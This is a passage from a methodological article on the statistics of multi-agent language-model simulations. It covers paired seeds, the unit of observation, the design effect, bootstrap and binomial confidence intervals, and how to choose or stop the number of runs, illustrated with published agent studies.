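The figures probably understate how much multi-agent simulations vary between runs. Each score averages 500 separate problems, which evens out much of the luck. With its other harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 52.9% of the problems at least once in five attempts but only 15.5% in all five, so the result depended on the attempt for about 37% of them. A simulation often produces one connected history with one outcome, such as whether the fish stock survived, so there is nothing to average within the run.

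### Comparing conditions with paired seeds

When the aim is to compare two conditions, a researcher can run both with the same list of seeds and take the difference within each pair. If *X* and *Y* are the results of the two conditions for one seed, then

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y)

When two conditions use the same seeds, the covariance between their results is positive if a seed that gives a high result in one condition tends to give a high result in the other. Suppose the results in each condition have a standard deviation of 10 points, and so a variance of 100. If the runs are unrelated, the difference between the two results has a variance of 200. If the paired results have a correlation of 0.9, the covariance is 90 and the variance of the difference falls to 20. Pairing then gives the same precision as ten times as many unpaired runs.

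Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, measured the benefit of pairing seeds in a simulated economy of 100 households and a government that learns to set taxes. Sharma compared economies with and without a universal basic income, running both on the same 22 seeds. Across three government objectives and two outcomes, the correlation between paired results ranged from 0.68 to 0.99.

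When the government aimed at both growth and equality, the basic income lowered the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, by 0.039. The paired 95% confidence interval for the change was −0.052 to −0.027. Treating the same 44 runs as unrelated gave an interval of −0.097 to 0.018, too wide to show whether the policy had any effect. According to Sharma, the intervals differ because the seed largely determined which of a few tax regimes the government settled on, and the basic income only adjusted the details.

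Sharma's agents, which are not language models, learned by trial and error in a program where the seed controls all the randomness. With a hosted language model, two paired runs share only the simulated world. Even when researchers run the model on their own hardware, changing the condition usually changes the prompt, so the same random draws select different words. Once an agent writes a longer reply than its counterpart in the other run, the two runs no longer use the same draws at the same points. After that, they may be no more alike than runs with different seeds, and the covariance drops towards zero.

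In that case, pairing does little harm beyond slightly widening the intervals when there are few seeds, but it doesn't reduce the number of runs needed. Sharma warns that if the covariance is negative, paired runs give a less precise comparison than unpaired runs. It is sensible to report the correlation rather than assume that pairing helps.

*But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) used paired seeds with self-hosted language models. In its town of 100 agents, replacing Qwen3.8-27B with gpt-oss-20b changed all eight measured outcomes, and each outcome moved in the same direction for all nine seeds. Median wealth, for example, fell by 22.9%. Removing the agents' memory had no detectable effect on wealth or inequality, but that comparison used only six seeds.

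The study also included a placebo, which assigned agents to places differently and should have made no difference. Regmi and colleagues describe all its results as null, but their table shows 9.0% more tool calls and 15.5% fewer failures of economic tools, and each change went in the same direction for all six seeds. Either the layout matters or six pairs can produce such consistent differences by chance. Both possibilities cast doubt on the one effect the researchers detected from removing memory, a 2.2% fall in failed invitations to talk, which rests on equally weak evidence.

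Branching is an alternative that doesn't depend on seeds. The researcher runs a simulation to a certain point, copies it, and changes something in only one copy. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) used this design to test whether an agent notices that a tool has stopped working. After 40 turns, the session split into branches in which a different group of tools became reliable and a control branch in which nothing changed. Branching suits language models because their early choices can persist. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, tended to commit early to one group of tools and stay with it. Branches of the same session share that first choice, so chance differences in it don't affect the comparison.

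When researchers test a change on a restored copy of a run, the control must also be a restored copy. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) restored exact snapshots of 24 mid-run states in newly seeded processes. Five copies of the same snapshot always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run's continuation in 9 of the 24 states in one set of tests and 20 of 24 in the other. This is probably because the original had already used part of its random sequence, while the copies started from the beginning. A researcher who compared an altered copy with the original run would mistake this difference for an effect of the change.

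### What a temperature sweep can establish

A temperature sweep repeats an experiment at several temperatures to see whether the result depends on the setting. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) used a temperature of 0.2 for its main results. Its sweep tested two models at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, measuring how likely an agent was to adopt an opinion given how many others held it. The curves nearly coincided. This is good evidence that the exact choice of 0.2 didn't matter for those models, but weak evidence about how they would behave at 1.0.

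*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* tested five temperatures from 0 to 2.0 and found no steady trend in how varied the conversations were. Phi-4's runs differed more from one another at temperature 0 than at some higher temperatures. Testing only a low and a high temperature can therefore miss what happens in between.

Temperature can also change how often agents in a group give the same answer. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) studied games in which players win either by giving the same answer or by giving different ones, and repeated them at the lowest and highest temperatures each model allows. Agents agreed more often at the lowest temperature in every version of the game. Two copies of a model with the same prompt and little randomness tend to give the same answer, which helps when the game rewards matching and hurts when it rewards differing. At both temperatures,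 the models were better than people at matching and worse at differing.

A temperature sweep supports claims about the temperatures and models it covered. The most useful temperature to include for a claim about deployed agents is the one they use.

Some providers don't let researchers set the temperature at all, as with Anthropic's current interface. The study then has to describe the model as the provider serves it. Several precautions help:

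- Vary the names, turn order and starting positions from run to run, so that the runs don't all begin identically.
- Alternate between conditions instead of finishing one before starting the next, so that server traffic and unannounced changes affect both alike.
- Run the sweep on an open model in the same simulation. If the result changes sharply with temperature there, the hosted result needs more caution. If it doesn't, the hosted model could still be sensitive.

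Asking the model in the prompt to be more or less random does not replace setting the temperature, because the request changes the scores the model gives to possible next tokens and leaves the temperature at the provider's setting.

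## What counts as one independent observation

Thirty runs of a ten-round prisoner's dilemma between two agents contain 600 choices. A researcher could give the sample size as 600 (choices), 60 (agents, counted separately in each run) or 30 (runs). The margin of error would be more than four times as wide with 30 as with 600. For comparing two conditions, the right number is nearly always 30, because both agents in a run read the same table of past moves and every choice depends on it.

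*What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?* (Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò, 2018) gives three requirements for a separate observation. The researcher must assign it to a condition independently of the others and apply the treatment to it independently, and the observations must not influence one another. In the paper's example, students copy each other's answers when the examiner leaves the room, so their scores become more alike and the average looks more precise than it is. The usual remedy is to count the next unit up, here the whole class, as one observation. Counting each student as a separate observation is called pseudoreplication, and Lazic and colleagues found this error in 46% of a random sample of 200 animal studies.

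Agents in a simulation usually fail these requirements. Researchers normally assign whole runs to conditions, and the agents influence one another by design. In GovSim, one agent that empties the lake leaves the other four with nothing to catch. Assigning treatments to individual agents within a run doesn't solve the problem. If one of two players gets a persona that makes it defect more, its partner will probably defect more too.

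The naming game is an extreme case. Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026), in *ODD+LLM*, rebuilt a published version in which 24 agents meet in random pairs and earn points for choosing the same letter, M or Q. Within a run, nearly all the agents end up using the same letter. With the standard prompt, 7 of 20 runs settled on M, a share of 0.35 with a 95% confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.57. This interval includes 0.5, so groups may be equally likely to settle on either letter. Counting all 480 agents separately would wrongly shrink the interval to about 0.31 to 0.39 and make it seem certain that groups favour Q. Since agents with no history chose M 68% of the time, groups would then seem to reverse their members' initial preference.

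Downes and colleagues also reviewed 28 published simulations. In 37% of them, a reader could not work out how many runs there had been.

### Which level supports which claim

Simulation data are nested. Rounds belong to an agent, agents to a run, runs to a prompt and prompts to a model. More data at one level helps answer questions about that level but does little to answer questions about the levels above it.

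| Level | What more of it shows | Claim it can support |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rounds within an agent | How one agent behaved over time | Existence claim |
| Agents within a run | How the members of one group differed | Existence claim about that group |
| Runs within a prompt | How much outcomes vary under one wording | Frequency or causal claim about the conditions tested |
| Prompts within a model | Whether the result depends on the wording | Generality claim across prompts, for that model |
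| Models | Whether other models behave the same way | Generality claim across models |

A deployment claim needs evidence from outside this hierarchy.

Lazic and colleagues give the example of a monkey that looks at 100 pictures while a researcher records one neuron. The 100 trials are a valid sample for that neuron, but they provide little evidence about other monkeys. Likewise, 100 runs of one prompt on one model can establish what that model does with that prompt. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) makes the same point about agents that attempt a set of tasks. Repeating each task reduces the noise in its success rate but not the differences between tasks, so additional repeats eventually do little to reduce the overall uncertainty.

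*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* reports only one run for most of its conditions, because computing time was short. Its confidence intervals come from resampling the agents, 625 of them in one network. The intervals therefore reflect how much the agents differed within that run and can't show how differently a second run would have gone.

### The design effect

How much information the agents within a run add depends on how alike they are. Suppose each run has *m* agents, each agent's result has variance σ², and the results of any two agents in the same run have correlation ρ. The sum of the *m* results contains *m* variances of σ² and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by *m*² gives the variance of the run's average:

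Var(average) = (σ² / m) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The part in square brackets is the design effect, which the survey statistician Leslie Kish described in 1965. Dividing the number of agents by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent agents that would give the same precision. ρ is the intraclass correlation. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as the share of total variance that lies between clusters. The clusters here are runs.

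With 8 runs of 8 agents and a within-run correlation of ρ = 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 7 × 0.5 = 4.5. The 64 agents are equivalent to 64 / 4.5, or about 14, independent observations, and the correct confidence interval is 2.1 times as wide as one calculated as if all 64 were independent.

| ρ | 8 runs of 8 agents are worth | 8 runs of 1,000 agents are worth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 64 | 8,000 |
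| 0.05 | 47 | 157 |
| 0.2 | 27 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 14 | 16 |
| 1 | 8 | 8 |

At a correlation of ρ = 0.5, increasing each run from 8 agents to 1,000 adds less than two effective observations, whereas doubling the number of runs doubles the total. In large populations, even a small correlation greatly reduces the effective sample size. At ρ = 0.05, 8,000 agents provide only 157 effective observations.

A correlation of 0.5 is high for research on people. According to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, most values in practice lie between 0 and 0.20. Correlations among language-model agents can be much higher, and in the naming game they are close to 1.

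The same formula works at other levels. *Who Gets Named* (2026), which studies which people language models mention by name, collected 2,400 answers, 20 to each prompt. The correlation within prompts was 0.258, so the answers were equivalent to 407 independent ones. This correction applies when the two sides of a comparison use different prompts. If every model answers every prompt, comparing models within each prompt removes the differences between prompts, much as pairing seeds can.

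In *Business Arena* (2026), a simulated market with ten runs per model, differences between models accounted for 62.6% of the variance in final net worth. The average of a model's ten runs has a reliability of 0.944, which makes it a good basis for ranking these models. For a claim about language models in general, however, ten runs of one model count as only about 1.5 independent observations.

*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) applied the idea to copies of a model that debate a question. On hard arithmetic problems, 30 copies of Qwen2.5-7B that debated gave answers about as varied as those of 1.8 independent agents. When each copy revised its answer alone, the figure was about 6. Agreement between the debating copies rose from 0.51 before they saw each other's answers to 0.78 afterwards.

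On a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, agreement between the copies was already 0.97 before any debate. The copies share weights and read the same question, so they would presumably agree just as well with copies in another run. This agreement is therefore not the ρ needed to compare runs, which measures how much more alike two agents are when they belong to the same run.

### SocCogEval: identical agents, with and without conversation

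Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, tested how conversation affects agents that start out identical. Their experiment, SocCogEval, uses eight copies of Qwen3-122B with the same instructions and sampling settings. The agents form a committee that divides a budget among five purposes. In the Greenfield scenario the budget is $10 million for community grants, and in Riverton it is $5 million to help a manufacturing and technology firm adopt AI. Four agents receive a private brief with one set of priorities, and the other four receive a brief with different priorities.

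The agents then talk in pairs for 30 rounds, only within their own group of four. Before and after, each answers the BFI-10, a ten-item personality questionnaire designed for people and unrelated to budgets. It scores five traits from 1 to 5. An agent's drift is the sum of the absolute changes in its five scores. Each run counts as one observation, the average drift of its eight agents. In a control condition, agents receive the same briefs and answer the questionnaire twice without talking. In another condition, agents write privately about the budget instead of talking, using the same number of model calls.

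| Condition | Runs per scenario | Mean drift, Greenfield | Mean drift, Riverton |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Briefs and conversation | 8 | 1.680 | 1.625 |
| Briefs and solo writing | 5 | 1.450 | 1.425 |
| Briefs only | 5 | 0.762 | 0.713 |

Compared with briefs alone, conversation increased drift by 0.917 in Greenfield (p = 0.0008) and 0.912 in Riverton (p = 0.0039), or about 0.18 points per trait. The p-values are exact and come from reshuffling the condition labels of whole runs, with eight runs in one condition and five in the other. In Greenfield, every run with conversation drifted more than every run without it.

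The control agents, which never talked, drifted too, because they answered at a temperature of 0.7. To remove this noise, Zheng and colleagues gave the saved agents the questionnaire again at temperature zero. The differences grew to 1.227 (p = 0.0008) and 1.094 (p = 0.0031). These larger differences are weaker support than they seem, because the control agents had the same prompt before and after. Their drift was therefore zero, and any added text that changed even one answer would have produced a positive difference. The check also reused the original conversations, so it added no new runs.

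Solo writing is the stricter comparison, and it produced about three quarters of the increase in drift seen with conversation: 0.688 in Greenfield (p = 0.0159) and 0.713 in Riverton (p = 0.0079). Conversation increased drift by a further 0.230 and 0.200, but neither difference was significant (p = 0.143 and 0.392). Conversation may still add something, since the Greenfield interval runs from −0.03 to 0.48. But the experiment mainly shows that a model answers a questionnaire differently after a long text, whether or not anyone else wrote part of it.

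Zheng and colleagues also tested five further model variants, with three runs per condition and scenario. Averaged over the two scenarios, conversation increased drift in all five, by between 0.09 (GPT-4.1-mini) and 3.13 (Qwen3-VL-32B). Five positive results out of five give a one-sided p-value of 0.031. However, the DeepSeek result is doubtful because the runs with conversation are logged as "deepseek-chat" and those without it as "deepseek-v4-flash", so the difference in drift may partly reflect a change of model. Without DeepSeek, four positive results out of four give p = 0.0625.

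Larger tests, with eight runs against five, gave clearer results. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Seed-2.0-mini drifted significantly more after conversation in both scenarios, and Llama-4-Scout did in Riverton. GPT-4.1-mini's drift increased by only 0.112 and 0.003, and neither increase was significant. GLM-4.7-Flash answered so erratically that its results are inconclusive. The effect therefore occurs in more than one model, but some models barely show it.

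Zheng and colleagues did not register the personality questionnaire as their main outcome in advance, so nobody outside the team can check that it was always meant to be. They also measured conformity to a majority and consistency across rewordings, and in Greenfield neither differed between conversation and briefs alone. Picking the best of three measures can't explain the main result by itself, because its p-values stay below 0.012 even when multiplied by three. The possibility is still a reason to repeat the study with a registered main outcome, especially to test the small difference between conversation and solo writing.

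### Drift is not the same as dependence

Zheng and colleagues correctly conclude that each interacting population is one observation, but the drift does not establish this. Agents are dependent when those in the same run are more alike than those in different runs of the same condition. Drift can occur without such dependence. If conversation made every agent one point more extraverted, the average would change, but the agents' deviations from it would remain unrelated.

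Zheng and colleagues also measured the correlation between agents in the same run, and found little. In the runs with conversation, the intraclass correlation of drift was −0.079 in Greenfield and 0.034 in Riverton. The negative value means that agents in the same run were slightly less alike than agents in different runs. The highest value, 0.129, came from Greenfield agents that never talked to one another, so it is probably due to chance. At face value, these correlations make the 64 conversing agents equivalent to 64 independent observations in Greenfield and about 52 in Riverton.

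Counting each agent as an independent observation on that basis would be rash. With eight runs of eight agents, the standard error of a correlation near zero is about 0.07, so the true value in Riverton could plausibly be 0.17, which would make the 64 agents equivalent to about 29 independent observations. The calculation also treats all eight agents in a run alike, although the two groups of four never spoke to each other. And a low correlation on a personality questionnaire doesn't guarantee a low one for other outcomes, such as budgets or wording. Zheng and colleagues found that agents in the same group stated their beliefs about the budget in increasingly similar words over the 30 rounds of conversation, which did not happen when agents wrote alone.

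Some of the study's results depend on whether the analysis counts agents or runs. Riverton agents with both briefs and conversation drifted more than agents with neither, with p = 0.002 by agents and p = 0.0545 by runs. In a check with a simpler memory system, the Greenfield p-value was 0.00000006 by agents and 0.10 by runs, the lowest possible value with three runs on each side. Zheng and colleagues rely on the run-level p-value for the memory check. For the Riverton comparison they report both, but they use the agent-level one to decide that the result meets a criterion for their main claim. Their test of whether agents predict their own group's budgets better than the other group's also counts agents (n = 64). Those agents had talked with their own group and heard nothing from the other, so better predictions for their own group are expected.

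The run remains the safe unit for claims about a population of agents, even if conversation has no more effect than solo writing. Researchers assign conditions to runs, can't rule out influence between agents in advance, and rarely have enough runs to measure ρ precisely. *Analyzing two-stage experiments in the presence of interference* (2016) used simulated households to show the effect of ignoring this kind of grouping. Nominal 95% intervals that ignored the households contained the true value less than 95% of the time, and coverage fell further as the correlation within households rose.

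The simplest correct analysis, which Lazic and colleagues recommend, is to reduce each run to a single number, such as its average, and compare those numbers. Clustered standard errors are an alternative that keeps the individual agents in the calculation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) describes them as a sliding scale, from counting every answer separately when answers within a cluster are unrelated to counting each cluster once when its answers are identical. This method is unreliable with few clusters, though. *GYROval* (2026) reports that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests give false alarms 8% to 12% of the time instead of the intended 5%, and eight runs provide only eight clusters.

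Agents can count as separate observations if they never read one another's output, as in the condition with briefs only, and if the claim is limited to that prompt and model. Once agents interact, a researcher who needs more observations needs more runs. Splitting the same 64 agents into 32 pairs would give four times as many runs as splitting them into eight groups of eight, but the results would be about pairs rather than groups of eight.

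## Bootstrap confidence intervals

After reducing each run to a single number, the researcher needs a margin of error for the average or for the difference between two conditions. The bootstrap treats the observed runs as the whole population of possible runs, draws new samples from them, and records how much the result varies across samples. It needs no formula for the standard error, so it also works for statistics such as medians and ratios. However, its intervals are too narrow when there are only a few runs, as is usual in agent simulations.

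### Ten runs, worked through

Suppose a researcher plays the repeated prisoner's dilemma five times with each of two personas and gets these (invented) cooperation rates:

| Condition | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persona A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.86 |
| Persona B | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.60 |

The observed difference is 0.26. The percentile bootstrap, the simplest version, works like this:

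1. Draw five runs at random from condition A, putting each one back before the next draw, so that some runs appear twice and others not at all.
2. Do the same for condition B.
3. Subtract the average of the B draws from the average of the A draws. If the draws are 0.9, 0.7, 0.7, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5, 0.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6, the difference is 0.82 − 0.54 = 0.28.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 about 10,000 times.
5. Sort the differences and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of a 95% interval.

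If the runs in the two conditions share seeds, the researcher draws pairs of runs instead.

Ten runs allow 5⁵ × 5⁵ = 9,765,625 equally likely resamples, few enough for a computer to check them all, and the exact percentile interval is 0.10 to 0.42. With 10,000 random resamples, either end may be 0.02 closer to the middle, because the difference changes in steps of 0.02 and both cut-offs fall close to a step. A smooth curve with the same spread would give 0.11 to 0.41.

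The classical alternative is Welch's t interval, which allows the two conditions to have different variances:

difference ± t × √(s_A² / n_A + s_B² / n_B)

The sample variances are 0.013 and 0.025, so the standard error is √0.0076, or 0.087. Welch's method gives 7.3 degrees of freedom, for which the multiplier *t* is 2.35. Welch's interval is therefore 0.26 ± 0.205, or 0.055 to 0.465, which is 28% wider than the bootstrap's. Both intervals exclude zero, but the lower end of Welch's is about half that of the bootstrap's.

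### Why the bootstrap is too narrow with few runs

The bootstrap estimates variation from how far the runs lie from their own average. Because that average is calculated from the same runs, they lie closer to it than to the true average, and the bootstrap underestimates the variation. The usual sample variance corrects for this by dividing by *n* − 1, where the bootstrap in effect divides by *n*. With five runs per condition, the bootstrap's standard error is √(4/5) times what it should be, or 0.078 instead of 0.087.

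The bootstrap also doesn't account for error in the estimated standard error. Five runs can be unusually similar by chance, and the t interval allows for this by using a multiplier of 2.35 instead of the 1.96 used for a large sample. Because of both shortfalls, a nominal 95% bootstrap interval for this kind of comparison contains the true difference only about 88% of the time if the run results are normally distributed.

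*What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap* (Hesterberg, 2014) calculates the same two effects for the average of a single group. The interval misses the true value 15.4% of the time with five observations, 9.6% with ten, 7.2% with 20 and 5.6% with 80. People tend to save the bootstrap for small samples and use classical formulas for large ones, which Hesterberg calls backward.

With three runs in one condition, the 95% percentile interval is the range from the lowest run to the highest. One resample in 27 (3.7%) consists of three copies of the lowest run. The method cuts off only the lowest 2.5% of resamples, so the lower limit equals the lowest run's result. The upper limit equals the highest run's result for the same reason. If the results are symmetrically distributed, all three runs fall on the same side of the true average one time in four, so the interval contains the true average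 only 75% of the time.

### Cluster, two-level, crossed and bias-corrected versions

Resampling whole runs is already a cluster bootstrap. If a run has eight agents, a resample includes all eight or none, which preserves any correlation among them. May, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Agents Across Runtime Contracts*, applied the same idea to agents that solve tasks by writing Python code. They tested 12 tasks under eight limits on tool calls per turn. Each resample drew whole tasks with all eight of their scores, because drawing the 96 scores separately would have treated scores from the same task as unrelated.

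A two-level bootstrap resamples twice, for example first prompts and then runs within each chosen prompt. It is meant for claims that extend beyond the prompts tested. Resampling prompts alone already captures much of the noise between runs, since each prompt's average contains it, so also resampling runs counts some of that noise twice. Resampling agents within a run is worse when the agents interact, because it creates groups that never played together.

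In a crossed design, every seed is run on every task, so neither is nested in the other. The crossed bootstrap resamples seeds and tasks independently and uses the score for each resulting pair. May and colleagues used it in the main part of their study. They had trained some agents in an environment where Python variables persisted between turns and others in one where the variables were cleared, then deployed each kind in both environments. Scores were lower when the training and deployment environments differed, and they asked how much this penalty grew when the limit on tool calls fell from 80 per turn to 25.

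With three training seeds and eight tasks, the penalty grew by 0.45, on a scale where 1 is the best possible score for one agent. The crossed interval was 0.13 to 0.71, but May and colleagues sensibly declined to rely on it with so few seeds and tasks. Three seeds allow only ten different selections, and one resample in nine contains the same seed three times. May and colleagues relied instead on the direction of the effect, which was positive for every seed (0.37, 0.47 and 0.51). That is modest evidence too, because three unrelated results would all be positive by chance one time in eight. A larger test with 25 tasks gave an interval of 0.04 to 0.57, but it used only one seed, so the interval can't reflect differences between seeds.

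The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) bootstrap takes different percentiles from the same set of resamples. It adjusts the cut-offs for the share of resampled results below the original estimate and for the skew of the data, which it estimates by leaving out one observation at a time. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026), a paper on software for evaluating language models, recommends BCa as having better coverage than the percentile method, especially for skewed data. But BCa has no correction for narrowness, as Hesterberg points out, so it doesn't solve the problem of few runs. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) tested both versions on simulated evaluations with fewer than 100 observations and found bootstrap intervals too narrow nearly everywhere. For paired yes-or-no data, no bootstrap method reached its stated coverage even with 100 observations.

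Two less common versions do address the narrowness of bootstrap intervals. The expanded percentile interval uses more extreme percentiles, such as the 0.1th and 99.9th for five observations, but Hesterberg found that its coverage was still poor at that sample size. The bootstrap-t calculates a t statistic in every resample and uses the distribution of those statistics in place of the standard t table. It had the most accurate coverage overall in Hesterberg's simulations, which included skewed data.

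### All-or-nothing outcomes and identical runs

GPT-4o kept the fish stock alive in all five of its original GovSim runs. Every resample of five successes is five successes, so the bootstrap interval runs from 100% to 100%. The textbook formula for a rate, p̂ ± 1.96 × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), fails in the same way. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out that it can also produce limits below 0% or above 100%. (CLT stands for the central limit theorem, which justifies the formula for large samples.)

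Better methods ask which true rates are compatible with the count. The Wilson interval does this with a normal approximation:

[p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities. A Bayesian interval starts from the assumption that every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely and updates on the runs. These are the results for GPT-4o's five successes out of five and Claude 3 Opus's three out of five:

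| Method | 5 of 5 runs | 3 of 5 runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Textbook formula | 100% to 100% | 17% to 103% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 100% to 100% | 20% to 100% |
| Wilson | 57% to 100% | 23% to 88% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 48% to 100% | 15% to 95% |
| Bayesian | 54% to 99.6% | 22% to 88% |

Comparisons between conditions have the same problem. Llama-3-70B failed in all five standard runs and succeeded in all five with the universalization sentence, so the bootstrap estimates an improvement of 100 percentage points with no uncertainty. The Bayesian interval that Bowyer and colleagues recommend for such comparisons runs from about 30 to 96 points. The sentence clearly helped, but ten runs are too few to estimate the improvement precisely.

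An interval can also have zero width because the runs are copies of one another, which can happen at temperature zero. The Wilson and Clopper–Pearson intervals would treat five copies of a successful run as five independent successes, so the researcher has to compare the runs' logs before using either method.

### Where published advice disagrees

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends standard errors based on the central limit theorem and says bootstrapping is unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated. This is good advice for the benchmarks it was written for, which have hundreds or thousands of questions, but Bowyer and colleagues object that many newer benchmarks are much smaller. They simulated data sets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions with known true rates, and found that both the central limit theorem and the bootstrap gave intervals that were too narrow.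 Even with 100 questions, the 95% interval based on the central limit theorem contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. With clustered questions, only a Bayesian model of the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size.

Arawjo is stricter still. After simulating yes-or-no, continuous and rating-scale data, Arawjo advises against bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 observations, and the accompanying software reports no statistics with fewer than 15. Like Bowyer and colleagues, Arawjo recommends the Wilson interval for a single yes-or-no rate. But for paired yes-or-no comparisons, Arawjo prefers an adjusted version of the textbook formula because it had better worst-case coverage than a Bayesian method that Bowyer and colleagues proposed.

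Arawjo's cut-off would rule out an interval for the ten-run example and for all of the GovSim experiments. That seems too strict for expensive multi-agent simulations. The cut-off is a convention that Arawjo describes as only loosely based on simulation results, and a wide t interval from five runs is more informative than an average alone. But the t interval depends on the run results being roughly normally distributed, which five runs can't establish.

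The computer scientists Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards*, class the Wilson interval as unsound because its coverage reaches 95% only on average over possible true rates. They recommend Clopper–Pearson, which guarantees at least 95% for every true rate, but Bowyer and colleagues consider it too wide in practice. Both descriptions are accurate. With five runs and a true success rate of 97%, the Wilson interval contains the true rate 86% of the time and the Clopper–Pearson interval 99% of the time. Wilson is usually good enough for a table of ordinary success rates. The guarantee is worth the extra width for a rare but dangerous behaviour, such as price fixing between sellers' agents, because the true rate may well lie near zero, where Wilson's coverage can also fall below 95%.

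For outcomes such as an average cooperation rate, Welch's t interval is a better default than the percentile bootstrap when each condition has only a few runs. Reporting every run's result beside the interval is easy and lets readers check for skew or outliers.

### Choosing the number of runs

A researcher can choose the desired margin of error and work backwards. If the margin for a rate *p* is to be ±*w*, the textbook formula gives

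n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / w²

Estimating a rate near 50% with a margin of ±10 percentage points takes about 96 runs (3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01). Halving the margin requires four times as many runs, so a margin of ±20 points takes about 24 and ±5 points about 384. Estimating the difference between two independent rates near 50% with a margin of ±10 points takes about 192 runs in each condition. At the prices Larooij and Törnberg quote for a modest simulation, 96 runs would cost $480 with the cheaper model and $9,600 with the stronger one.

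Fewer runs are needed when the average varies little from run to run. In the ten-run example, narrowing the margin for the difference from ±0.205 to ±0.10 would take about 16 runs per condition if the two variance estimates are right. But a standard deviation estimated from five runs is very uncertain. The true value could plausibly be nearly three times as large, which would multiply the required number of runs by eight. A small pilot study therefore gives only a rough estimate of how many runs are needed.

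Rare behaviours need a different calculation. If agents never collude in 96 runs, the Clopper–Pearson interval still extends to a collusion rate of 3.8%.

### Stopping when the interval is narrow enough

A researcher can keep adding runs until the interval reaches a chosen width, instead of fixing the number of runs in advance. Statistical model checking, a family of methods from computer science, automates this for any simulator that can run repeatedly and return a result. In *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models*, Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues (2026) used it on Schelling's segregation model, with a language model making one resident's judgements about its neighbours. They set a maximum width of 0.1 for the 95% interval around the share of satisfied residents at each of 60 steps.

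Twenty runs were enough, both with the language model and without it, because the outcome varied little between runs. A simulation in which one early defection changes the whole outcome would probably need many more. Avoiding unnecessary runs matters because the runs with the language model took 8,917 seconds in total, compared with about two seconds for the original.

MultiVeStA, the tool that Blando and colleagues used, is one of several whose stopping rule Budde and colleagues class as unsound. The rule recalculates the interval as runs arrive and stops once it is narrow enough, so it tends to stop when the runs so far happen to be unusually alike. The interval's coverage approaches 95% only as the requested width shrinks towards zero. For example, if each run either succeeds or fails and agents succeed 90% of the time, the first five runs are all successes in 59% of experiments. A researcher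 who checked the textbook interval after those five runs would find that it had zero width and stop with an estimate of 100%.

Several remedies keep the guarantee:

- Fix the number of runs beforehand from the worst case. One simple bound requires at least ln(2/δ) / (2ε²) runs for a margin of ±ε and an error probability of δ. For ±10 points at 95% confidence, that is 185 runs. Clopper–Pearson needs far fewer. For ±1 point, Budde and colleagues give 9,701 runs against 18,445 for the simple bound.
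- Spend part of the permitted error on a rough first estimate, then calculate how many further runs are needed given that estimate.
- Use a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that remain valid together however often the researcher looks. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) brings this approach to model checking.

Adding runs until the interval excludes zero is much worse than stopping at a chosen width. With enough checks, the interval will exclude zero by chance even if there is no effect.

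### What the interval leaves out

An interval from resampled runs describes how results would vary if someone ran the same conditions again. In Ye and colleagues' game, the cooperation rate fell when the same persona was written as a list instead of prose. An interval around the prose persona's rate could not have been used to predict the size of that fall, and more runs would only have narrowed the interval.

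Results can vary far more between set-ups than between runs. *HumanStudy-Bench* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) had agents repeat 12 classic experiments on people and scored how often the agents' data supported the same conclusions. The standard errors were about 5%, small enough that the main results omit them. Rewording the prompts without changing their content moved the score by up to 8.8 percentage points. Varying the description of the participant each agent played, from none to a full life story, produced differences of more than 32 points.

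Bootstrap intervals also don't account for scoring errors. If the platform records unreadable replies as defections, every resample contains the same mistake. Scoring errors are a greater risk when a language model grades the logs, because its biases can differ between conditions. Arawjo found that close agreement with human graders doesn't remove this risk. For several common measures of agreement on rating scales, false positives were most frequent when agreement was between 0.80 and 0.90, a range usually described as almost perfect. Researchers can correct both the average and the interval by having people grade a random sample of the logs and using those grades to estimate the model's bias.

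The interval also doesn't account for the choice of model. Resampling 30 runs of GPT-5.2 produces an interval for GPT-5.2 only. An interval meant to apply to untested models has to treat each tested model as one observation.

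## Permutation tests

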